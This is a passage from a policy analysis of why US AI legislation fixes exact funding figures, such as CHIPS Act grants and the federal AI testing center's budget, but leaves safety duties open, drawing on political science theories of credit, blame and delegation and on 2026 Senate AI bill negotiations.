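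An auditor could check, at least roughly, whether the Department of Energy had cleaned and organized the data. Although the second sum is just as exact, it is much harder to say what would count as misusing it, since almost anything the nuclear agency does with AI could speed up a mission.

### $39 billion for chip factories

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set exact sums for a program aimed at bringing the manufacture of computer chips, including those that run AI systems, back to the United States. Its first part put $50 billion into a fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Of this, $39 billion was for companies that build or expand factories, and the Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) lists the other $11 billion as research money.

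Congress divided the $39 billion by fiscal year and allowed the Commerce Department to use up to $6 billion of it for loans and loan guarantees. It also reserved $2 billion for older types of chip, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). Because Congress had appropriated the money, the department could spend it without waiting for another vote.

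**The tax credit.** The act also created a tax credit for investment in chip factories. A company claims a credit on its own tax return, so it needs to know the rate and which spending counts:

*credit* = *rate* × *eligible spending*

The CHIPS Act's investment tax credit covered 25 percent of eligible spending until the 2025 reconciliation law raised the rate to 35 percent. A company with $10 billion of eligible spending would receive $3.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion. The credit is available for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, and it has no overall ceiling, so its total cost depends on how much companies build. The definition of eligible spending was also open to interpretation, and in 2024 the Treasury decided that makers of wafers for solar panels could claim the credit too.

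Congress specified $39 billion but described its purpose much more loosely. It told the Commerce Department to give priority to factories that would fill "gaps and vulnerabilities in the domestic supply chain" and secure the chips needed for national security and essential parts of the economy. It also let the department pay the "reasonable costs" of running a factory.

*Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined how the department used this discretion. Companies submitted 103 applications. By July 2025 the department had chosen 40 projects by 19 companies and awarded them $30.9 billion in direct funding, plus $5.5 billion in loans to two of the companies. Officials considered six criteria and gave most weight to economic and national security. The others included commercial viability, technical readiness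 and plans for training workers.

For every project it funded, the department found that the security and economic benefits outweighed the downsides and risks. The draft Great American AI Act would apply a similar test to frontier models. Officials can use a test that leaves this much to judgment to award billions of dollars as well as to decide what counts as safe.

The department also chose the size of each award. Awards ranged from 4.6 to 38.8 percent of a project's expected capital spending, with a median of 14.2 percent. For a hypothetical $5 billion factory, that range would be $230 million to $1.94 billion. Officials aimed for the smallest amount that would get the company to finish the project, taking the tax credit into account. They had settled most awards by January 2025, when the credit was still 25 percent, so its later increase gave many of those companies more support than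 officials had assumed when setting the awards.

In 27 of the 40 projects, the company agreed to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. The first profit threshold for sharing ranged from about $3 million to $29.2 billion, and the government's share ranged from about 2 to 31 percent. The department set 161 milestones across the projects and pays only after a company proves it has reached one.

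Congress did settle some of the conditions. Companies had to use the money for facilities in the United States, and the law called for limiting each project to $3 billion. Companies that miss their target dates may have to pay money back. Putting these beside the department's choices gives a picture much like the earlier ones of safety duties:

| Question | Answer | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
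| How much money in total? | $39 billion | Congress |
| What is it for? | Filling gaps in the supply chain and supporting national security | Congress in broad terms, Commerce in detail |
| Who receives it? | 19 companies, for 40 projects | Commerce |
| How much does each project get? | 4.6 to 38.8 percent of its expected capital spending | Commerce, under a statutory limit |
| On what terms? | Milestones, repayment and profit-sharing | Partly Congress, mostly Commerce |

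### Intel's award becomes a shareholding

The terms an agency negotiates can also change after the award. In November 2024 the chipmaker Intel won about $7.9 billion for its factories. In August 2025 the Trump administration negotiated a new deal, under which the government would release $8.9 billion and receive 9.9 percent of the company. The Congressional Research Service attributes $5.7 billion of that money to the factory award and $3.2 billion to a separate program for military chips. Intel reported that it no longer had to meet the milestones in its original contract. The government may buy another 5 percent of Intel, at $20 a share, if the company's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 percent.

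The $39 billion stayed the same, but Intel's grant for reaching construction milestones became a purchase of shares with no milestones attached, without a vote in Congress. It is uncertain whether the law permits such a change, and Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or the administration could undo the deal. The administration seems to be deciding case by case whether to take equity. GlobalFoundries, another recipient, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department proposed giving the mining company USA Rare Earth $277 million and a loan of up to $1.3 billion in return for equity.

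The amount in a funding provision is usually exact, but its purpose, recipients and conditions may be as open as any safety duty. The consequences differ because a chipmaker can turn down funding terms it dislikes, while a developer cannot opt out of an unclear safety duty and may be fined for misreading it.

### Authorized and received

The second part of the CHIPS and Science Act dealt mainly with research, and there Congress mostly authorized money instead of appropriating it. The National Science Foundation's figures show how much difference this made:

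| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58 percent |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 54 percent |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.8 billion | 49 percent |

Over the three years, Congress authorized $50.2 billion and appropriated $26.9 billion. For 2027, the authorized sum rises to $18.9 billion, but the administration has asked for $4.0 billion, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $8.8 billion.

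The Congressional Research Service found that appropriations also fell short of the large increases that laws passed in 2002, 2007 and 2010 authorized for the foundation. After inflation, the foundation received only $195 million more in 2025 than in 2003.

An appropriation is much firmer but still not a guarantee. For 2025 Congress gave the foundation $234 million to build major research facilities and labeled it emergency funding. President Trump disagreed that there was an emergency and canceled the money. In 2026 Congress appropriated the $251 million the administration had requested for the same account. The request set aside $201 million of this for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a national computing center led by the University of Texas at Austin. For 2027 the administration wants $81.5 million for the facility.

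Funding for federal AI testing is far smaller. Congress appropriated $55 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2026, with $10 million of it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. Roll Call gives the center's share as "up to" $10 million, which would make it a ceiling rather than a promised budget. Several other exact figures are in circulation for the same office:

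| Figure for the center | Status |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriated for 2026 |
| $20 million a year | Authorization in the bill the House Science Committee approved |
| $27 million | The administration's request for 2027 |
| $100 million a year | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment |

The center can spend only the first of these. Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026, but Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had not finished its 12 annual spending bills by November 30. A stopgap law funds agencies at existing levels until December 11. Such laws typically also prohibit new activities, so an office waiting for a larger budget cannot count on hiring the staff it planned.

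The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, began as a pilot program in 2024. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to establish it in law. The bill would make the program harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund its computers through later appropriations.

### Is an authorization only a promise?

One objection to the contrast between money and safety is that an exact figure may be as symbolic as a duty that nobody enforces. Congress can authorize $17.8 billion and provide less than half of it, and the bill's sponsors can claim credit for the larger number either way.

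The objection is right for much of the research half of the CHIPS and Science Act, but it has less force against the $39 billion for factories, which Congress appropriated in the act itself. Even an authorization has some legal effect, because members of the House can generally object to an appropriation for a program that no law has authorized, although the House often waives that rule. An exact authorization also lets anyone calculate how far funding fell short, which isn't possible with a standard such as a developer's "reasonable care." In 2026, the National Science Foundation received 49 percent of its authorized sum.

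The objection does show that precision is poor evidence of commitment. A developer may be fined for ignoring a vague duty, but Congress faces no penalty if it never appropriates the exact sum it authorized. A fair comparison would therefore be between duties in force and money that agencies can spend. For the government's AI testing center, that was at most $10 million in 2026.

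## What legislators gain by leaving safety duties open

Budget procedure explains why a grant has a dollar figure but not why a safety duty uses the word "reasonable", since no rule of Congress stops legislators from listing the tests a developer must run. Political scientists have proposed several explanations, most of them decades before anyone drafted an AI bill. Most assume that members of Congress want to be reelected. Their predictions are fairly similar for subsidies but differ for safety duties, and one predicts exact wording where AI bills have open wording.

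### Credit for a dam or a computing center

In *Congress* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew wrote that members try to win reelection by advertising their names, claiming credit and taking positions. A member claims credit by trying to make voters, or some other useful audience, believe that he or she personally caused the government to do something they like. Those people then have a reason to keep the member in office, because he or she may do it again.

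Mayhew argued that a member of Congress who claims to have curbed inflation will convince hardly anyone, because Congress has 535 members, many others supported the same bill, and voters can't check who did the work. Members therefore look for what he called particularized benefits. Such a benefit goes to one person, group or district, on a scale that lets a single member plausibly claim it, and seems to depend on a decision that member helped make. In Mayhew's example, voters expect their representative to bring home dams, so he may get credit for one he had nothing to do with.

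A national computing center in Austin or a chip factory in Ohio can earn credit in the same way. Mayhew's argument therefore predicts funding that members can divide among places and groups, but it has less to do with exact sums. Social Security checks are exact to the dollar, but Mayhew excluded them from particularized benefits because the government doesn't hand them out case by case. An exact figure may still help with publicity, since "$201 million for Austin" fits easily into a press release. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, points out that legislators must publicize their work to benefit from it.

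A safety duty gives legislators much less to claim credit for than a subsidy does. If it works, a catastrophe doesn't happen, and no member can show that the duty prevented it. Mayhew's account suggests that legislators will use such a duty mainly for position taking, in which the public statement itself wins support, whether or not anything follows from it. A vote for "reasonable care" expresses concern about AI as effectively as a vote for forty named tests, and the vaguer duty takes far less work to draft. A vague statement is also safer when constituents disagree. Mayhew wrote that in the late 1960s only an inept politician could fail to find an inoffensive position on the Vietnam War.

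Mayhew made an exception for small, attentive audiences. Interest groups have the resources to follow committee work, so a member can credibly tell them that he blocked a bill or added an amendment. In the 1960s the postal unions watched the committees that handled their members' pay and rewarded helpful legislators with money and volunteers. In an AI bill, a single definition could earn a member this kind of credit with a developer or an advocacy group even if no voter heard of it. When such a group wants precise language, the member has a reason to write it, because he can claim credit for it.

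### Blame for a cost

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a law gives one voter $100 and takes $100 from another, the second is more likely to remember it at the next election. Politicians respond by keeping painful questions off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing the decision to someone else, or joining whichever side proves popular.

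Legislators can state the size of a grant with little risk, because its cost is absorbed into the federal budget and rarely creates an obvious loser. If they write an exact safety duty, companies may complain that a required test delays a useful product. If a model passes the test and then causes a disaster, the public may blame the legislators who chose the test. When the law instead requires reasonable care, legislators can say that the company was careless or that the judge misread the law.

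However, Weaver's argument can also explain precise wording. He observed that politicians give up discretion even when keeping it would let them claim credit, and they can do this with an exact formula too. In 1972 Congress tied future Social Security increases to inflation, which spared later Congresses an annual decision but also denied them the popularity of voting for a raise. A threshold of 10^26 operations in an AI bill similarly spares legislators from deciding whether a particular company falls under the law. Blame avoidance explains why legislators want the painful decision out of their hands, whether they put it in an automatic rule or leave it to a judge.

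In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argued that voters can hold their representative responsible for an effect only if they notice it, connect it with something the government did, and connect that action with what their representative did. Arnold called this traceability. A new factory meets all three conditions if the local member announced the grant and comes to the opening.

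If a duty of reasonable care raised the price of an AI subscription by $2 a month, a customer could blame a senator only after learning that the developer had hired more safety staff after a court ruling, that the ruling interpreted a particular statute, and that the senator had voted for that statute four years earlier. Few people would learn all of this. An exact ban on a popular chatbot feature, starting on a date in the statute, would be much easier to trace to the senators who voted for it. Arnold's argument therefore predicts open wording for duties whose costs reach the public. Open wording gives legislators little protection from developers, whose lobbyists know how each senator voted.

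*The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, a preprint, notes that Arnold's claim had received little empirical attention despite its prominence. Its two survey experiments found that political elites respond to how traceable a policy is. This supports the mechanism, but politicians risk much less by stating a preference in a survey than by casting a recorded vote.

Voters may still blame legislators who leave a duty open. An election opponent can point out that the incumbent voted for a law that required almost nothing. In *A Theory of Legislative Delegation*, Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson (1982) thought this would seldom matter, because the attack works only when voters are sensitive to small losses or the losses are large. They are probably right about a subscription that costs $2 more. By the same reasoning, though, an open-ended duty would protect legislators least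 after an AI catastrophe, the event they most fear, because the losses would be very large.

### Giving the decision to an agency

In *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, Fiorina (1982) asked why Congress sometimes creates a regulatory agency instead of writing a law for the courts to enforce. He offered several tentative answers. According to the best known, when Congress writes a specific law and leaves it to the courts, its members get all the credit from those who gain and all the blame from those who lose. When an agency enforces the law, some of both goes to the agency.

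The argument is easy to put in symbols. Let *G* be the credit a legislator would get from a specific law and *D* the blame. If an agency absorbs a share *g* of the credit and a share *d* of the blame, the legislator does better with the agency when

*d* × *D* > *g* × *G*.

Suppose a hypothetical law would win a senator 3 points of support and lose 2, for a net gain of 1. If an agency takes a third of the credit and three-quarters of the blame, the senator keeps 2 points of credit and half a point of blame, which raises the net gain to 1.5.

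How legislators share credit and blame with an agency depends on who is organized. Aranson and colleagues explain that a well-organized group knows where its benefits or costs came from, whereas the general public may not. With a chip subsidy, the manufacturers know that Congress provided the money, but taxpayers may blame the Commerce Department for a badly chosen project. Delegation is attractive to legislators here, and Congress did leave the choice of projects to the department.

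The costs of a safety duty fall instead on a few organized developers, who will blame Congress whatever agency it creates. The benefits go to an unorganized public, which might thank the agency rather than Congress. Fiorina's model therefore predicts that Congress will write more precise statutes and rely more on courts. Some environmental laws fit this prediction well. In 1970, for example, Congress told carmakers to cut emissions of certain pollutants by 90 percent within a few years. AI safety duties distribute costs and benefits similarly, but recent bills leave the conduct standard open.

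Before there were any AI bills, Aranson and colleagues argued that the prediction seems to confuse how specific a law is with whether an agency or a court enforces it. These are separate choices, since a court can enforce a duty of reasonable care that the legislature has hardly specified. The difference between cars and AI may also be partly technical. Engineers in 1970 could measure carbon monoxide from an exhaust pipe, but no instrument gives a comparable reading of catastrophic risk.

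Legislators can also influence an agency much more easily than they can influence judges. They can criticize its decisions, intervene for a constituent who has trouble with it, and put pressure on it through its annual budget. A legislator who values this leverage should prefer "the Secretary shall set reasonable testing requirements" to a bare duty of reasonable care. The responsibility-shifting argument therefore explains delegations to agencies better than it explains duties that go straight to court.

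### Who gains and who pays

In the 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*, James Q. Wilson turned the difference between organized and unorganized groups into a general typology. He asked whether a policy's benefits and costs fall on a small group or on many people, and gave a name to the politics that each combination tends to produce. The AI examples here are new:

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
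|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: publishers and AI developers fight over copyright | Entrepreneurial politics: a few developers must reduce risks to everyone |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: taxpayers fund chip factories | Majoritarian politics: taxpayers fund broad public services |

In client politics, a subsidy's recipients have a strong reason to work on the details of the bill, while each taxpayer loses too little to object. A chip company with billions of dollars at stake will carefully study the definition of eligible spending. The typology therefore predicts that subsidies will be detailed, at least on the points that matter to recipients.

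Safety duties fall under entrepreneurial politics, in which the people who benefit are unorganized and the companies that bear the costs are organized. Such laws usually need a politician or campaigner who can mobilize the public, often after an accident or scandal. The effect on wording is less certain. Sponsors who expect public attention to fade may write exact duties while they can, as Congress did with car emissions. If they lack the votes, they may have to accept an open duty, and the companies can still press their case when an agency or court decides what it requires.

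In 1964, Theodore Lowi drew a related distinction between distributive policies, which hand out benefits that the government can divide into small pieces, and regulatory policies, which impose a general rule on a class of people or firms. (He put transfers between large social groups in a third category.) Congress can usually settle a dispute over distributive policy by adding another project, so the winners never have to confront the losers. If Ohio and Arizona both want a chip factory, Congress can pay for two. It can't settle a dispute over whether developers may release a model before an outside test in the same way, because one rule has to apply to every firm.

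Lowi's distinction explains why legislators agree more easily on money than on safety rules. Some safety rules can still be precise, because legislators can sometimes compromise on a number. If one group wants companies to report incidents within 24 hours and another prefers 30 days, they can settle on 15 days. They have no obvious midpoint when they disagree about how safe a model should be.

### One text for opposing sides

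Besides hiding a burden, open wording can help legislators agree, even if every voter knows who voted for what. Two groups that would never accept each other's version of a rule may both accept a phrase that each hopes a court will read its way.

Congress left a key phrase open to interpretation in 1887, when it created a commission to regulate the railroads. The bill restricted charging more for short journeys than for long ones under "substantially similar" conditions. Members disagreed about whether competition on a route made the conditions different. Aranson and colleagues recount that Representative Dibble objected that some members were voting for the phrase because they thought it meant one thing, and others because they thought it meant the opposite. The senators who had negotiated the final text replied, in effect, that courts would interpret the phrase and that members should consider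 the likely ruling when they voted. Railroad executives and their critics both saw dangers in the new commission, but a majority preferred it to a more specific law.

Almost a century later, Justice William Rehnquist made a similar complaint about the federal workplace safety law, which required the government to limit toxic substances "to the extent feasible". He called this requirement a legislative mirage, "appearing to some Members but not to others".

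Aranson and colleagues built on Fiorina's work to explain why both sides might prefer such a text to a compromise. They compare an open delegation to a lottery. In their example, Congress has to limit a pollutant at somewhere between 0 and 20 parts per billion. It could choose 10, or it could let an agency decide without knowing what the agency will choose. Suppose, with invented values, that environmentalists would value a limit of 0 at 100 points, a limit of 10 at 30 points and a limit of 20 at nothing. Industry has the reverse preferences and also values the middle at 30. If the agency is equally likely to choose any of the three limits, each side expects

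(100 + 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ 43 points.

Both sides prefer the lottery to the certain 30 points from a compromise. If they valued the middle at 70 instead, the lottery would be worth about 57 points and both would choose the compromise. The argument depends on each side caring much more about winning outright than about avoiding defeat. Aranson and colleagues acknowledge that economists usually assume people dislike such gambles, but they think people with intense preferences may be different.

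Optimism could produce the same result even if neither side likes taking risks. If developers expect judges to read "reasonable care" narrowly, and safety groups expect them to read it broadly, each side will think the deal favors it until after the vote, when at least one will be disappointed.

If legislators use vague wording because they need to reach agreement, subsidies should have exact sums, since negotiators can settle on a figure between $20 million and $100 million. Safety duties should be vague only where negotiators disagree. The Great American AI Act draft fits this pattern better than it fits a general preference for vagueness. The draft alone doesn't show whether its two sponsors, who come from opposite parties, disagreed about what "acceptable" mitigation should mean or whether neither of them knew.

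### The reasons drafters give

For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional staff over five months in 2011 and 2012. Almost all were lawyers responsible for drafting federal laws. Fifty-four worked for Democrats and 52 for Republicans. The other 31 were nonpartisan, and most of these came from the two offices of professional drafters that serve the House and Senate. Every interview covered the same 171 questions, and respondents could add comments.

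When Gluck and Bressman asked why statutes contain ambiguities, most respondents accepted several reasons:

| Reason for ambiguity | Share of respondents who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Need for consensus | 99 percent |
| Complexity of the issue | 93 percent |
| Lack of time | 92 percent |
| Wish to delegate decisions to an agency | 91 percent |

These figures strongly suggest that compromise is a cause of unclear law, but they don't show how it ranks against other causes. A drafter could accept both compromise and haste as reasons even after seeing compromise blur one phrase and haste blur fifty. Respondents also weren't asked what they meant by ambiguity, so their answers may cover both vague words such as "reasonable" and plain gaps in the text.

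The sample has limits too. Gluck and Bressman estimate that Congress had about 650 such lawyers, so their sample covers roughly a fifth, all volunteers. Respondents seem to have been older than their colleagues and to have attended higher-ranked law schools. The main limit is that the drafters were describing their own work. Blame avoidance was not one of the four reasons, and few people would want to tell a researcher that their employer left a duty vague to escape responsibility.

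Other answers count against the idea that Congress habitually avoids hard choices. Only 28 percent said drafters intend agencies to resolve major policy questions, while 99 percent said drafters intend them to settle details of implementation. Some said political controversy leads Congress to write more specific laws, because members don't trust an agency with a sensitive decision. One cited a 2008 law on consumer products, which drafters made very specific because they knew the responsible agency had problems. One drafter admitted that "sometimes you have to punt," but by these drafters' standards Congress ought to decide how much risk AI developers may impose on the public, since that is surely a major question.

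*Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, a second article from the same survey by Bressman and Gluck, points to less deliberate causes. Respondents repeatedly brought up the division of work among committees, the central role of nonpartisan staff and the growing use of unusual procedures. These can leave a law inconsistent without anyone planning it. The stray cross-references in the Great American AI Act draft are a likely example.

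The 93 percent figure for complexity supports the simplest alternative to the strategic theories, that legislators write "reasonable" because they don't know what to require. Ignorance and strategy often lead to the same words, but they are easier to tell apart where drafters could have been exact. For example, the Great American AI Act draft sets no minimum level of harm for "critical safety incidents", though choosing one would have taken no scientific discovery. Haste, disagreement or a deliberate wish for early warnings seems a more likely reason for this omission than ignorance. Ignorance is a much better explanation for the vagueness of "acceptable" mitigation, because nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk.

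The survey also predates the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright*. At the time, 58 percent of respondents said the courts' old deference to agencies played a role in their drafting. Drafters now have more reason to delegate explicitly when they want an agency to decide.

### Congress in autumn 2026

The Senate's negotiations over AI offer a first test of these theories. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarizes what was known in mid-September about a draft from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe,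 and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text.

According to Stan, the dispute was about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. This is roughly what to expect when senators need to reach agreement. Senators who differ about how much safety to require can agree on a goal, but they then have a strong reason to fight over who will apply it, because whoever applies it will make the policy.

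The plan to override state laws may have helped sustain the bargain. The Senate's near-unanimous vote against a state-law moratorium in 2025 suggests that preemption alone was not popular. Pairing it with a duty of care gives senators who worry about AI a reason to accept it. Companies could be free of some state laws as soon as the act took effect, but the public would have to wait for an agency or court to decide what the new duty requires. How balanced this exchange is depends on text the negotiators were still discussing.

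Other senators had proposals that were easier to state. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, described a bill from John Kennedy, a Republican, that would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, and one from Bernie Sanders, an independent, that would ban artificial superintelligence. A third, from the Republican Josh Hawley and sponsors in both parties, covered national security, civil liberties and labor. Setting the clearest cases beside the Take It Down Act gives this comparison:

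| Measure | Main requirement | Wording of the requirement | Position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours | Exact | In force |
| Kennedy's bill | Build in a shutdown mechanism | Names the safeguard | No vote expected |
| Sanders's bill | Do not create superintelligence | A ban that depends on one definition | No vote expected |
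| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Open | Still in negotiation |

Exact duties do not always meet more resistance. The Take It Down Act passed partly because few legislators wanted to defend fake intimate images of real people. The Kennedy and Sanders bills had stalled, but so had almost everything else. Senators in both parties told the Associated Press that they expected no action on AI, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". His remark fits Weaver and Wilson, who would both expect legislators to wait until doing nothing becomes the more dangerous choice.

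The open-ended draft had more powerful sponsors than its rivals. Its wording may have made their cooperation possible, or the majority leader's support may matter more than the wording. Strictness also complicates the comparison, because Sanders's ban would stop a line of research altogether, and companies and senators may object to that however precisely the ban is written. Separating the effects of strictness and precision would require comparing a lenient but precise duty, such as running five named tests, with a strict but open-ended one, such as taking every possible precaution.

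Four measures are enough to show that Congress can pass an exact duty, but far too few to show whether exactness lowers a bill's chances of passing. A better test would follow many bills from first draft to final vote and record whether their conduct standards became looser. If sponsors loosened a standard just before opponents joined them, the need for agreement is a good explanation. If the standard was already open in the first draft, before any bargaining, it is more plausible that sponsors didn't know what to require or wanted to avoid blame.

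### Lobbying over the words

California legislators loosened a safety duty in 2024 while considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from very large AI models. An earlier version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. In July the AI developer Anthropic asked legislators to amend the bill to rely less on enforcing detailed rules before any harm occurred and more on holding companies responsible afterwards. In August the bill's author, Scott Wiener, accepted several changes that Anthropic and others had sought, and the new text required "reasonable care" instead. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in September.

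The amendment replaced one open phrase with another. Courts know "reasonable care" better because negligence law uses it, and many readers thought it demanded less than an assurance would. Lobbyists can thus change how strict a duty is without making it noticeably more or less precise.

In Washington, one of the sources for the Senate draft was a lobbyist involved in the talks. So at least one private interest took part before the public could read the text, though this doesn't show which wording the lobbyist wanted.

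Companies sometimes prefer exact rules to open wording. A developer may want an exact rule so that its engineers know when they have finished, or so it can show a court that it complied. An established company may welcome a list of tests that a smaller rival cannot afford. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, supported slowing down the industry. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he had never seen an industry ask for regulation in this way.

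Executives' appeals for regulation complicate Wilson's typology, in which their companies would be concentrated opponents. But an executive can ask for regulation without asking for exact rules, and can support "strong safeguards" in public while the company's lobbyists resist each specific test.

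## When uncertainty makes delegation the better choice

Legislators may write "reasonable" into a law because they don't know what safe conduct requires, even when they have no opponents to win over and don't fear blame. A chief executive who asks for "strong safeguards" may not know which tests they should include, and most legislators know less. Delegating the question to someone better informed can then make sense, as long as that person wants roughly the same result. Political scientists use a simple mathematical model to work out when delegation is worthwhile, and they have tested its predictions on several hundred American laws.

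### The cost of a fixed rule

Suppose a legislature has to decide how strict the safety tests for new AI models should be. Write *p* for the policy, measured from the legislators' best guess, so that 0 is the best guess and positive numbers are stricter. The right level depends on how dangerous the models turn out to be, which legislators don't know when they vote. A random shock, *s*, represents what they don't know, and

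*outcome* = *p* + *s*.

The shock is positive if models turn out safer than expected, which makes any given test stricter than it needs to be, and negative if they turn out more dangerous, which makes the same test too weak. The legislature wants an outcome of 0, where the tests match the danger. Its loss is the square of the outcome, so missing by 2 is four times as bad as missing by 1, and tests that are too strict are as bad as tests that are too weak by the same amount.

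Suppose the shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3. If the legislature writes a fixed rule, its best choice is *p* = 0, and the outcome then equals the shock. The expected loss is the average squared shock, or variance. For an evenly spread shock with a range of 6, this is 6² / 12 = 3.

The legislature can instead let an agency choose the policy. The agency sees the shock before choosing, but it wants an outcome of *b* instead of 0, perhaps because its staff are more cautious than the legislators. It sets *p* = *b* − *s*, which cancels the shock, so the outcome is always *b*. The legislature's loss is therefore *b*², which depends on the agency's bias but not on the shock.

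With a bias *b* of 1, the legislature's loss is 1 under full delegation and 3 under the fixed rule, so it should delegate. With a bias of 2, the loss from delegation rises to 4, so the legislature should write the rule itself, even though the agency knows much more. The two losses are equal when *b* is √3, or about 1.73.

### Delegation with a limit

Legislators can also let the agency choose within limits, which is called bounded delegation. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) gives the example of a farm law that lets officials set price supports between 60 and 90 percent of parity, a benchmark for fair farm prices.

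In the model, the agency wants stricter tests than the legislature does, so the useful limit is a maximum. Suppose the law caps the policy at 3 − *b*. With a bias of 1, the cap is 2. The agency would like to set *p* = 1 − *s*, which exceeds 2 whenever the shock is below −1. That happens one-third of the time, because shocks between −3 and −1 make up 2 of the 6 units in the range. In those cases the agency sets the policy at 2, and the outcome falls somewhere between −1 and 1, with an average square of 1/3. The rest of the time the cap makes no difference and the outcome is 1. The expected loss is

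(1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 1) = 7/9 ≈ 0.78.

The same steps work for any bias between 0 and 3. The cap applies with probability *b*/3, and the outcome then lies between −*b* and *b*, with an average square of *b*²/3. Otherwise the loss is *b*². Adding the two parts gives

(*b*/3 × *b*²/3) + (1 − *b*/3) × *b*² = *b*² − 2*b*³/9.

| | Bias of 1 | Bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 3 | 3 |
| Full delegation | 1 | 4 |
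| Delegation with a cap | 0.78 | 2.22 |

Bounded delegation beats both alternatives in each column because the cap stops the agency from adding its own preference in the cases where it would choose the strictest policies. The best cap is 3 − *b*, since it makes the outcomes in the capped cases average 0. This cap tightens as the bias grows. At a bias of 3, it allows nothing stricter than 0, the agency always chooses 0, and the result is the same as a fixed rule.

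An agency that is too friendly to industry would have a negative bias, and the legislature would need a minimum instead of a maximum. The calculation is otherwise the same.

For AI safety, the weakest assumption is probably the squared loss, which treats excessive caution and excessive risk as equally bad. The delegation model therefore allows a cap that applies when AI models turn out to be most dangerous and, in the very worst cases, leaves the tests weaker than the legislature would want. Legislators who fear a catastrophe much more than a delayed product should give a cautious agency more room than these figures suggest.

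### Why the size of a grant is different

If Congress gives a university $20 million, no shock in AI development changes the amount the university receives, so in this respect the legislature loses nothing by writing a fixed sum into law. Shocks do matter when legislators care about what the money achieves, such as how many advanced chips a factory produces. Congress delegates in those cases too, as it did when it let the Commerce Department choose which factories to fund.

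The model does suggest why funding laws have ceilings. An agency that wants a bigger budget is strongly biased toward spending more, and an appropriation caps its spending while leaving it some choice below the cap. In this sense, an exact sum is a kind of bounded delegation. About half the laws in Epstein and O'Halloran's data limit how much an agency may spend on some activity. But the model doesn't explain why a testing center should get $20 million instead of $100 million.

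### Discretion in 257 laws

Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress to a company that can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Writing a detailed law takes time and expertise, while delegating means losing some control. They therefore predict that Congress will delegate more on complex subjects and less when it distrusts the president.

To test this, they examined 257 major laws passed between 1947 and 1992. They used published summaries to count each law's main provisions and to find the share that gave the executive branch a decision to make. They also checked for 14 kinds of constraint, such as time limits, public hearings and required reports. Their formula for discretion amounts to

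*discretion* = *share of provisions that delegate* × (1 − *share of constraints present*).

A law that delegates in 20 of its 40 provisions and includes 7 of the 14 constraints would score 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. The average law scored 18 percent, and only nine scored above 50 percent. Congress delegated in a fairly steady share of provisions over the period but attached more and more constraints.

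Both predictions held. Under divided government, when the president's party doesn't control both chambers of Congress, laws gave the executive about 4 percentage points less discretion, compared with an average of 18. The researchers measured complexity mainly by the number of hearings a committee held, and laws from committees with more hearings gave the executive more discretion. Judging from the published coefficient, 24 more hearings than average would add roughly 2 points.

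Blame avoidance alone does not easily explain the result for divided government, because a legislator who only wants to escape blame should be happy to give a painful decision to a president from the other party. Caring about the policy outcome would give the legislator a reason to hesitate, since the other party's appointees will have a larger bias.

The evidence on complexity is weaker. A committee may hold many hearings because a subject is technical or because it is controversial, and Epstein and O'Halloran acknowledge that hearings collect political as well as technical information. A link between hearings and delegation could therefore arise because legislators lack knowledge or because they want to avoid a fight.

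Their measure also misses some delegations because it relies on summaries, which cover a law's main choices but can leave out hundreds of smaller ones. It scores the Internal Revenue Code of 1954 and several other tax laws at zero, although the New York tax lawyers mentioned earlier counted 550 delegations in the tax code.

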